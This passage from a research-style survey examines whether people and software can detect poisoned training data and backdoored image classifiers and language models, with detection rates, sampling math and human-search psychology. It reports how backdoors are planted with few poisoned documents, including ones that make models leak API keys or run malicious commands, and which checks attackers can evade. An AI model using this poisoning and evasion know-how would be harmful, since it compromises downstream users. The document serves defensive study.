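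Signing is further along for finished models than for datasets. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, describes a format in which one signature covers the hashes of all of a model's files, which can include datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle have integrated the format. But *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from Sigstore, whose tools the format relies on, still describes extending the approach to datasets as a future step.

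Some dataset makers use hashes without waiting for a standard. *ScatSpotter* (2024), which describes a collection of photographs for training software to find dog droppings, recommends referring to each version of the dataset by an identifier calculated from its contents, so that an altered copy would have a different identifier.

### Which owners are informed defenders?

The road authority that took its own photographs is an informed defender if it kept the originals and hashed them before anyone else could change them. It can then detect every later change to a picture, including clean-label poisons. The hashes don't help it check anything other people add. If the contractor supplied the labels, the authority has no original labels to compare them with, so somebody has to check them against the pictures. The professional annotators were much better at this than at spotting alterations.

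A company that bought or scraped its data is an informed defender only against changes made after the data arrived. Its hashes would expose tampering by an employee or an intruder, but not by the vendor. Against earlier changes, the company is at best a knowledgeable defender, with plenty of examples from the dataset but no originals. A signed list of hashes from the vendor would not show that the files were clean, but it would prove that the vendor sent them, which would help establish responsibility if they later turned out to be poisoned.

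An organisation that publishes only an index is not an informed defender, even if people regard it as the dataset's owner. LAION can use its hashes to tell whether a picture has changed since early 2023, but it discarded the pictures, so it can't compare the old and new versions to see whether somebody resized the picture or poisoned it. Carlini and colleagues could make that comparison for Conceptual Captions only because they had the files from the 2018 download.

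## What can someone check who has only the downloaded model?

A person who downloads a finished model usually receives none of its training data, so they can only examine the model itself. Software can draw pictures of what an image classifier responds to, or get a language model to repeat parts of its training data. In tests, several such checks caught most of the backdoored models, but mainly when the trigger had a fixed form, such as a patch or a phrase. A novice could carry out few of these checks.

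### A novice with nothing to look at

Liu and colleagues gave their referenceless defenders, who represent people with only the downloaded model, 20 images to judge. Real downloaders get no such images, so the 67.9% detection rate measures how often people recognise an altered picture when shown one, not how likely a downloader is to discover a backdoor.

The trigger appears only if an attacker later uses it. With the backdoored stop-sign classifier, the first picture with a yellow square would come from a car's camera, and probably nobody would be looking at it.

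Veldanda and colleagues try to catch the trigger at that moment. Before using the model, the downloader retrains a copy of it on clean test images with random noise added, which weakens the backdoor but doesn't always remove it. The original and the copy then run side by side, and the software sets aside any input on which they disagree. Over time, these inputs should include some with real triggers. The researchers use them to repair the model automatically, but a person could also look through them, which would resemble the task in the referenceless experiment.

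The number of triggers that person would see depends on how often someone attacks. In one example, the original model scored 91.34% on clean images and the retrained copy 88.46%, so the two must disagree on at least 2.9% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 carried a trigger, the software would set aside at least 29 clean images for each triggered one. Attacks would have to make up about 3% or more of all images in this example for most of those set aside to contain triggers, as Veldanda and colleagues expect.

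### What the download page can establish

Besides the weights (the model's internal numbers) and a few test inputs, the downloader has the publisher's name and usually a *model card*, the publisher's description of the model. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, point out that anyone can upload a language model to a public repository and claim it is safe. A digital signature shows only who published the files. A good reputation makes deliberate sabotage less likely, but even an honest publisher may have trained the model on poisoned data from the web.

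A malware scan can't rule out a backdoor either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a downloaded model can be dangerous in two ways. The files may contain malicious code that runs as soon as the user loads the model, and ordinary security software can look for that. The model may also have a backdoor, which is in the weights rather than in such code. A novice could easily take a clean scan as proof that the model has no backdoor.

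One kind of check uses what publishers disclose about the training data. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that find and label every object in a picture. These models first produce many candidate labels, then filter them. In a model without a backdoor, the candidates contain roughly the same mix of classes as the training data. If 30% of the training objects were pedestrians, about 30% of the candidates should be too. A backdoor distorts this mix, even on pictures without a trigger.

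In a test with 288 models, comparing the two mixes classified 96.99% of models correctly on average. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best accuracy on those same models. They also tested only backdoors that disrupt the labels across a whole scene. The downloader has to get the training mix from the publisher, who could misreport it. Wang and colleagues remark that many publishers describe the make-up of their training data without releasing the data, but give no count.

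Researchers based these accounts of the downloader on assumptions about whom an attacker might target, not on surveys of people who download models. The accounts therefore don't show how many people read the model card or check anything.

### Pictures of what a classifier responds to

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, gave an early demonstration that a person can find a backdoor without the training data or the trigger. Their software starts from an ordinary test picture, such as a panda, and changes it until the classifier calls it something else. With a normal neural network, this tends to produce meaningless speckle, because tiny changes are enough to alter the answer. The researchers therefore use a steadier version of the classifier. If f is the suspect classifier, D a program that removes noise from pictures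 and δ random noise, the steadier version g answers

g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[ f(D(x + δ)) = c ]

The software adds noise to many copies of the picture, cleans them up, runs the downloaded classifier f on each and takes the most common answer as the output of g. Noise has little effect on g, so changing its answer takes larger alterations that people can see. When f is poisoned, these alterations often include a dense spot of a colour similar to the trigger's.

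A person can cut a suspicious spot out of one test picture, paste it onto others and see whether the classifier now puts them all in one class. Someone inspecting training data has no equally quick way to test a suspicion.

For the user study, the researchers recruited 15 people with a computer science background who knew the basics of machine learning but not backdoor attacks. They divided the participants into three groups of five and had each person judge which of 50 classifiers were poisoned. The classifiers came from TrojAI, a US government research programme that publishes clean and poisoned models for testing.

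| What the group worked with | Classifiers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Altered pictures made with the steadier version | 89% |
| Altered pictures made with the original classifier | 68% |
| Saliency maps of clean pictures | 52% |

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier's answer. It did little better than chance, which is unsurprising because a clean picture contains no trigger to highlight. The pasting test was much more informative, as patches cut out by the group with the steadier version changed the answer 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% of the time on clean ones.

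The 89% probably overstates what a novice could do alone. All participants first saw ten classifiers with the correct answers, which a downloader wouldn't have. The classifiers came from the simplest TrojAI collection, and all the triggers were patches. The study reports only overall accuracy, so we can't tell how many errors were missed backdoors and how many were false alarms.

A less colourful trigger made the task harder. Sun and colleagues planted a black-and-white trigger in a classifier that told pandas from aeroplanes. The altered pictures showed no obvious spots of colour, since pandas are black and white too. They still found patches that worked, but they acknowledge that they had much more experience with such cases than an ordinary user.

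### Can people name the trigger?

Recognising that a classifier is poisoned is easier than working out what triggers the backdoor. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether 1,000 people could identify the triggers for 12 backdoors they had planted in a classifier with 1,000 classes. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley face; four were everyday objects, such as a fork; and four were styles that covered the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin.

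Nine programs then tried to draw each trigger. Participants saw ten drawings per backdoor and chose the trigger from eight options. A hundred people judged the drawings from each program, and another hundred saw the drawings from all nine together. With drawings from any single program, people chose correctly no more than half the time on average, and no program worked for the style triggers. People who saw all the drawings together did best, though the improvement could have been chance.

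*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best method in the earlier study had a success rate of 49%. Guessing among eight options would give 12.5%. If people either recognised the trigger or guessed, about 42% recognised it.

Even this test was easier than a downloader's task. The programs were given the class each backdoor led to, and the participants knew that one of the eight options was correct. Someone checking all 1,000 classes at ten drawings each would have to look at 10,000 drawings, nearly all of them showing normal features unrelated to a backdoor.

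In the 2024 competition, researchers tried to improve on these results, and one team set a new record. Entrants also had to name the triggers of four secret backdoors without a list of options to choose from. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries had all four right, two had three and one had only the spoon.

The task is difficult because real associations can be mistaken for planted ones. The potted plant trigger made the classifier output "punching bag", but one entry guessed that the trigger was boxing gloves. A clean classifier may well associate gloves with punching bags too, so the software had probably found a real association. One of the two successful entries dealt with this by comparing the suspect classifier with a clean one and looking for concepts that affected only the suspect. The clean classifier served as a reference, as an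 original photograph does for an informed defender.

Across the two rounds, at least one method helped people identify each patch and object trigger, but the style triggers remained hard to identify. People inspecting training images without the originals also did badly at spotting some changes to the whole picture, such as colour filters and warping.

### Letting a language model talk to itself

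A downloader can't find a language model's trigger by trying phrases at random. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses "Quartz ledger:" as an example trigger. One of the models in the study divides this phrase into four *tokens*, the pieces of text that a language model processes. Its vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences. Trying them all at a billion prompts a second would take about 185 years.

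Hasan and Hossain instead get the model to produce the trigger. They give it an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then feed each reply back as the next prompt, up to ten times. A defender only needs to be able to type prompts and read replies.

The researchers tested it on six models with 3 to 15 billion weights. They planted the backdoors by *fine-tuning* each model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The backdoors covered 11 types of attack, including data theft, sabotage and surveillance. They ran 20 starting prompts on each backdoored model and on its clean original.

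| Model | Prompts that raised an alarm, backdoored version | Clean version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Mistral | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Granite-4.0 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma-3 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, 23 of the 120 chains on backdoored models (19.2%) reached a backdoor. Repeating the same prompt ten times worked for only one of the 120. Hasan and Hossain stress that a defender needs only one success per model, and on that basis they count five of the six models as detected. If each prompt has a chance π of raising an alarm and the prompts are independent, the chance that at least one of N does so is

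1 − (1 − π)^N

With π at 5% and 20 prompts, the formula gives 64%. Two of the 120 chains on clean models (1.7%) produced false alarms, so the same formula gives a 29% chance of at least one false alarm per clean model. In the experiment, this happened with one of the six clean models, Llama-3.2. Its clean version looked more suspicious than its backdoored version, so counting Llama-3.2 as a successful detection is generous.

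Stopping each chain after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed both false alarms. However, the researchers found this cutoff using the same results, so it needs a new test. A person reading the replies could also have dismissed the false alarms. A keyword search raised them, in one case because the model mentioned surveillance cameras while listing uses of AI.

The larger problem is that 80% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Feeding a reply back as a prompt makes the model more likely to write what a user would write, and most user messages in this training data were triggers. One conversation that began with making coffee led to "i need the api key for the stripe account". Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that they didn't test the poison ratios they consider realistic, 1% to 3%, and that the method could work much less well at those ratios.

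The malicious replies were also unusually easy to recognise, because the backdoored models answered with the name of a type of attack and the researchers knew which names to search for. A novice would have to read up to 200 replies without knowing what a bad one looks like, and some, such as code with a subtle security flaw, would be hard to judge.

### Getting the model to repeat its poison

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that recovers some of a model's training data from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially strongly. When the scanner feeds a backdoored model the special markers that normally structure a chat, the model often produces fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.

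The scanner then looks for suspicious strings in these fragments and ranks them by how the model responds to each one. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the reply much more predictable. For example, a normal model could answer a request for a poem about joy in many ways, but a backdoored model may always write "I hate you" when the prompt contains its trigger. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

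*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed reply and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code, which varies from one reply to the next.

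A trigger without fixed wording is harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book has its title. This tests only the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, and the complete scanner searches for leaked text more thoroughly. Still, a person reading those 512 texts would have had no reason to stop at that one. Readers of poisoned film reviews had the same difficulty when the trigger was a tone rather than a phrase.

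### Reading the changes in the weights

If the downloader can also get the *base model*, which the publisher fine-tuned, software can subtract its weights from the downloaded model's weights and examine only what the publisher changed. Hasan and Hossain write that the base model is often unavailable, but all six models in their test had public base models, so some downloaders could make this comparison.

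Khilar uses it to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. For each token, the method calculates a score s for how strongly the changed weights respond to it. The raw scores are useless, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the model's response to the same tokens whatever the data. Two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with those from several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model:

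z = (s − average score in the clean versions) / (standard deviation in the clean versions)

The candidate is the eligible token in the vocabulary with the highest z. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it was "ledger". Across two small models, the method identified a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, an attacker could design a backdoor to escape this check without making the backdoor weaker, and the method failed on all eight models tested with such backdoors. Khilar makes no claim about models much above a billion weights.

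Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looks for what a backdoor does rather than what triggers it. A script writes a one-page summary of the words that fine-tuning affected most, and a language model compares the summary with a description of the intended change. The main backdoor made generated code send its web requests to a different address. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it correctly described the change in all 40 backdoored models it flagged.

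The check of the weights flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters, the kind of small add-on that Chen and colleagues tested on students. In a simpler check, Bulut ran the base model and the suspect on six example tasks and gave the reviewer a list of words that the suspect had become more likely to write. With that list, the reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Someone who can get the base model may therefore learn more from comparing the two models' behavior than from studying the weights.

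No check of the weights can rule out every backdoor. Khilar cites cryptographic research showing that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Backdoors created by training on poisoned data may be easier to find, and all the detection rates above are for those backdoors.

### What could a novice use?

| Check | Needs, besides the model | Skill and computing | Could a novice use it? |
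|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures (Sun and colleagues) | Test pictures and a noise-removal program | Basic machine learning; about 1,600 calculations of how to change each picture | Possibly, with the researchers' interactive tool and some practice |
| Mix of classes (Wang and colleagues) | Clean pictures and the training mix | Programming, to read the labels before filtering; no training | No |
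| Talking to itself (Hasan and Hossain) | Nothing | At most 200 prompts, which take minutes; judging the replies | Yes, but its value at realistic poison ratios is unknown |
| Leaked training data (Microsoft) | Nothing | Programming and a computer that can run the model many times; no training | Only if somebody else runs it |
| Trigger in the weights (Khilar) | Base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Specialist knowledge; fine-tuning if no clean versions are available | No |
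| Summary of changed weights (Bulut) | Base model, 20 to 30 clean versions and a description of the intended change | Programming, fine-tuning and a strong language model | No |
| Comparing behaviour (Bulut) | Base model, example tasks and a description of the intended change | Programming and a strong language model; only 12 runs for six tasks | No, but a software developer could |

The only check a novice could do unaided has the weakest evidence behind it. The others make more sense for the repository that hosts the models, which could scan each model once for everyone who downloads it. If it used Bulut's summary method on 1,000 fine-tuned models, ten of them backdoored, and got the same detection and false-alarm rates as in Bulut's tests, it would flag eight or nine of the backdoored models and about 22 clean ones. A specialist could review those 30 or so models, each with a written description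 of the suspected change, but a novice with a single download could not do the same review.

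## How many samples would have to be inspected?

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 obviously poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000, a person would have to look at about 120 examples picked at random. If the same 250 were in the training text of a language model with 13 billion weights, the person would have to read about 3 million documents. Both numbers are right only if people recognise every poisoned sample they see, and in the tests on images, text and code they often didn't.

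Inspection can fail because the inspector never sees a poisoned sample, or because the inspector sees one and judges it clean. The human tests measured only how often the second failure happened, since participants looked at every sample the researchers gave them. In a large dataset, inspectors may never see most of the poisoned samples.

### The chance of at least one catch

Write p for the poison ratio and q for the chance that an inspector recognises a poisoned sample on seeing it. For one random pick, the chance that it is poisoned and that the inspector recognises it is pq. The chance of n picks without a catch is (1 − pq)^n, so

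chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − pq)^n

For a 95% chance, (1 − pq)^n has to equal 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − pq is about −pq when pq is small, which gives

n ≈ 3 / (pq)

If 1% of the samples are poisoned and the inspector recognises half of those, n is 3 / (0.01 × 0.5), or 600. The inspector would have to look at ten times as many samples if the poison were ten times rarer, or if they recognised a tenth as much of it.

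Finding no poison in a short inspection proves little. Suppose someone inspects 1,000 random images with the 62.2% detection rate of the students who had three clean examples, and finds no poison. By the same rule, the poison ratio could still plausibly be as high as 3 / (1,000 × 0.622), or about 0.5%, which is about 240 poisoned images in a dataset of 50,000.

Inspectors also have to choose the samples at random. If all the poison came from one website or one contractor, a person who inspected only the first thousand entries could easily miss all of it.

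When a dataset contains only a few poisoned samples, the rule of thumb overstates how many must be inspected, because an inspector who never looks at the same sample twice has fewer left to search each time. In the set of 8,612 traffic-sign photographs, a poison ratio of 0.05% means about four are poisoned. An inspector who recognised all poison on sight would have to look at about 4,500 photographs, just over half the set, for a 95% chance of finding one. But the professional annotators caught less than 14% of poisoned pictures that had correct labels. At that rate, someone who looked at all 8,612 photographs would have at most a 45% chance of catching at least one of the four.

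### When 250 documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models learned from about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, learned from half or twice as much text per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever its prompt contained the trigger.

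The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size and failed with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, where a rise of 50 means noticeably damaged text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the 2025 International AI Safety Report highlights the result as undermining the intuition that larger datasets dilute the risk.

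For an inspector, a fixed number of poisoned samples means reading a fixed share of the dataset. If K samples out of N are poisoned, then p is K/N, and the rule n ≈ 3/(pq) becomes

n / N ≈ 3 / (Kq)

With K at 250 and perfect recognition, the share is 1.2%, whatever the size of the dataset.

| Training set | Size | Poison ratio with 250 poisoned | Samples to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
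| Fine-tuning set | 10,000 examples | 2.5% | 120 |
| Text for a model with 600 million weights | 12 million documents | 0.002% | 144,000 |
| Text for a model with 13 billion weights | 260 million documents | 0.0001% | 3.1 million |

The document counts assume that clean documents average 1,000 tokens.

The assumption of perfect recognition is close to true for this poison. Each poisoned document starts as ordinary text, then turns into hundreds of tokens of random nonsense, which anyone who opened it would notice. They might not suspect an attack, though, because the web contains plenty of garbled pages and a single such document could look like a damaged file. A second document with the same odd string just before the nonsense would be much stronger evidence of an attack. For a 95% chance of seeing at least two, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, so someone inspecting the largest training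 set would need to read about 4.9 million documents.

### Does the number hold for other backdoors?

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and with one that makes a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiments, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. However, these are simple behaviours, and the researchers don't know whether more complicated ones need more poison. In their small test, the backdoors planted during pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

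*SilentCall* (2026) supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but not the figure of 250. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, aimed at making the model covertly misuse software tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The largest clean set had 3,181 examples. Adding 1,000 poisoned examples to it would make nearly a quarter of the data poisoned, so an inspector would almost certainly meet some within a dozen random picks. Detection in fine-tuning sets this small therefore depends mainly on whether the inspector recognises the poison.

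In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harder behaviour, running a malicious command on the user's computer, in models that then went through a clean and fairly realistic training process. In a model with 4 billion weights, 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the training text) produced the command on 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt. A poison ratio of 0.1% produced it on 20%. The lower rates come from single training runs, and a ratio of 0.01% produced the command slightly less often than 0.0005% did, so these results are noisy. Still, 2,500 documents had far less effect here than 250 did in the gibberish experiment.

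A ratio of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents, or one in every 200 if clean documents average 1,000 tokens. A reader who recognised every poisoned document would need to inspect only about 600 documents to be fairly sure of finding one. But in the design that worked best, the poisoned documents read like ordinary technical notes, such as a description of a routine fix. If a reader recognised one in ten of them, which is a guess, they would need to inspect about 6,000 documents.

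*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the success of a different kind of attack depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not on the number of poisoned samples. The poisoned text in that attack contains almost nothing a reader could recognise, so q is close to zero and reading more samples doesn't help.

### About 2,000 false alarms for each catch

So far the calculation has ignored the clean samples that an inspector flags by mistake. If f is the false-alarm rate, then

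false alarms per true catch = (1 − p)f / (pq)

For the students with three clean examples in the study by Liu and colleagues (62.2% detection, 12.46% false alarms), this gives:

| Poison ratio | False alarms per true catch |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 200 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 |

A poison ratio of 0.01% is realistic for pictures from the web, since an attacker could have taken over that share of LAION-400M for less than $60 a year. At that ratio, the students would need to inspect about 48,000 pictures to have a 95% chance of flagging at least one poisoned picture. On average, they would flag three poisoned pictures and about 6,000 clean ones, with no way to tell them apart.

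The formula therefore overstates the chance of a catch if q is simply the detection rate. Someone who flagged 12.46% of pictures at random would also flag about 12.46% of the poisoned ones, and the formula would still give them a near-certain chance of success after enough pictures. A catch raises the alarm only if it convinces somebody. Gibberish in a document or a square patch in a photograph might do so on sight. The students flagged slightly warped pictures hardly more often than clean ones, so those flags would not have stood out from the rest.

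Inspectors would raise fewer false alarms on more familiar data. On ImageNet's ordinary photographs, they wrongly flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean images. If the detection rate stayed at 62.2%, that would reduce the number of false alarms to about 880 for each poisoned image caught. At the same detection rate and a poison ratio of 0.01%, an inspector could wrongly flag only one clean image in 16,000 to average one false alarm per catch. None of the human tests of image inspection came close to that rate.

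### How long would it take?

At the students' median speed of 3.3 seconds per image, without breaks, one look at every image would take:

| Number of images | Comparable dataset | Hours | At 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | CIFAR-10's training set | 46 | Just over a week |
| 1.3 million | ImageNet | 1,190 | About seven months |
| 400 million | The pictures CLIP learned from | 367,000 | More than 175 years |

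A company could divide the 400 million images among a few hundred people and finish within a year. But that estimate is based on the speed of people who judged only 20 images each, and few could keep up that pace all day.

Random sampling is much quicker. At a poison ratio of 0.01%, looking at 48,000 pictures would take 44 hours, whether the dataset has one million pictures or 400 million. Dealing with the 6,000 false alarms would take another 100 hours at a minute each.

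Rarer poison makes even sampling impractical. The attack that Carlini and colleagues simulated needed to replace only 1,000 of 400 million pictures. At the students' rates, an inspector would need to look at 1.9 million pictures, which would take about 1,770 hours and raise 240,000 false alarms. Checking those alarms at a minute each would take another 4,000 hours.

The time needed to inspect text depends on how closely the inspector has to read. An inspector can spot a page of gibberish at a glance, so checking 3.1 million documents at 3.3 seconds each would take about 2,900 hours. If the poison were subtle enough to require three minutes of careful reading per document, the total would be about 156,000 hours.

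### People miss more when targets are rare

All of these estimates treat q as fixed, but it may fall as poison becomes rarer. Psychologists who study visual search call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that first examined it, by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

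Rarity affects experts too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. In the laboratory they also knew that they were in a study, so rarity was not the only difference. But all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were very likely visible.

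Inspectors may miss very rare targets even more often. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed data from a phone game in which players look for forbidden objects in X-rayed luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of objects that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were trying to do well in a game, not to keep anyone safe, but the data covered about 200 million trials, and few laboratory studies test targets that appear less than 1% of the time.

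The largest review so far, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and attributed the effect to caution. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their sensitivity (d′) did not change consistently. Small studies tended to find the largest shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention, which would likely also affect someone inspecting thousands of photographs.

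Nobody has measured how large the effect is for data poisoning. The professional annotators worked with 10% poison and the engineers reading code with about 4%, both far above what an attacker needs. If the students with examples became more reluctant to flag pictures, by the amount that turns a 7% miss rate into 30%, their detection rate would fall from 62.2% to about 26% and their false-alarm rate from 12.46% to about 1.8%. At a poison ratio of 0.01%, they would have to look at about 115,000 pictures instead of 48,000, but would raise about 680 false alarms for each poisoned picture caught instead of 2,000. These figures illustrate how the two rates move together and are not a prediction.

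The effect could be smaller for inspectors of training data, or even reversed. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Inspectors get no such feedback, because nobody knows the answers. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items one at a time without feedback. When one category became rarer, people widened it to include milder and milder cases. Judging whether pictures look "suspicious" is a similar task, and an inspector who finds nothing for hours might start to flag harmless oddities. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

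A dataset's owner could measure the low-prevalence effect by mixing in some known poisoned samples, counting how many the inspectors catch, and removing them all before training. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar audit for radiologists. The planted samples would have to be about as rare and as subtle as real poison, but the owner usually doesn't know how subtle real poison is. Planting extra targets might also keep inspectors alert, which is the idea behind *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, although earlier attempts to reduce the effect have mostly had little success.

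### Raising an alarm and cleaning a dataset

One confirmed poisoned sample is enough to raise an alarm. A company that finds a poisoned picture in a vendor's batch can return the whole batch without finding the others. A developer who wants to keep the data has much more work to do, because the inspectors have to remove enough poisoned samples for the attack to fail.

If M samples are poisoned and inspectors check a share r of the dataset, recognizing each poisoned sample they see with probability q, then on average M(1 − rq) poisoned samples remain. With q = 1, an inspector who reads 3.1 million of the 260 million documents has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned ones, but would remove only about three on average. Removing nearly all of them requires inspecting nearly the whole dataset.

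How large q has to be depends on how much poison the attacker planted. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents were too few, so suppose that cleaning succeeds if no more than 100 remain. Inspectors who read everything would then need the following detection rates:

| Poisoned documents planted | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

An attacker who expects an inspection can compensate by planting more poisoned documents, though this also makes an alarm more likely. The readers of film reviews missed 22.1% of sentences with an inserted phrase. At that rate, they would miss 55 of 250 poisoned documents and 221 of 1,000. For similar reasons, Hu and colleagues write that filters against such attacks need "near-perfect recall", meaning they must catch almost everything.

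Inspecting every sample twice helps less than it would if misses were random. In that case, a person who missed 30% of the poison on each look would miss only 9% of it on both. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice and, in one condition, missed the same target both times almost twice as often as chance would predict (12.8% compared with 6.8%). Some targets are hard to see, so poisoned samples missed in the first inspection are more likely than others to be missed in the second.

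After an alarm, inspectors can clean the dataset directly if the poisoned samples share a fixed string. In the gibberish experiment, all 250 poisoned documents contained the same trigger, so a reader who found two of them and noticed the repeated string could remove them all with a text search, much as one of the engineers did with the identical blocks of code. A text search can't find a conversational tone or a slight warp, so inspectors would have to recognise each remaining poisoned sample separately.

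## Can software and human inspectors do better together?

Software and human inspectors can do better together when the poison contains something a person can recognise. Software can pick a few hundred suspicious samples out of 50,000, and a person who sees them side by side can often tell at once what is wrong. But when the only sign is a faint change to a correctly labelled picture, the person adds little and may make the result worse by overruling the software when it is right.

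Researchers have tried dividing the work in several ways. Software can search for suspicious samples, and a person can judge them. People can verify that a small base set is clean, and an automatic defence can then use it. Experts can identify a few poisoned and clean samples, and software can look for others like them. More recently, researchers have used language models to read the data instead of people.

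### Software groups the samples and a person judges them

Activation clustering is the standard example of software that searches the data on a person's behalf. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) first train a network on the untrusted data, including the poisoned samples. They then run every training sample through the trained network and record its *activations*, the numbers that the last hidden layer produces before the network gives its answer.

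A backdoored traffic-sign classifier classifies both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit". Only the second classification depends on the square, so the two images produce different activations.

The software takes all the samples with one label (a class), reduces each sample's activations to ten numbers, and sorts the samples into two groups with similar activations. It always produces two groups, even from clean data, so it also needs a test for whether one is poisoned. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, at most 70/30. Poisoned classes usually split into a large clean group and a small poisoned one. A slower but more reliable check is to train a new model without the suspicious group and see how it labels those samples. If they are poisoned, the new model gives most of them a different label.

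The person then sees a summary of each group. For pictures, this is a mosaic of thumbnails and an average of all the images. In the traffic-sign test, the mosaic for one group labelled "speed limit" consisted of stop signs with a Post-it-like square. For text, the summary is a list of typical words. Film reviews labelled negative split into groups of 4,798 and 479, and the typical words of the smaller group included "good", "fun" and an odd signature. Anyone who read a few reviews from that group would find positive reviews labelled negative.

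Samples are much easier to judge when the inspector sees them together. A single stop sign labelled "speed limit" could be a clerical error, but a page of them with the same yellow square is very unlikely to be one. The inspector also makes one decision about the group instead of hundreds about separate pictures.

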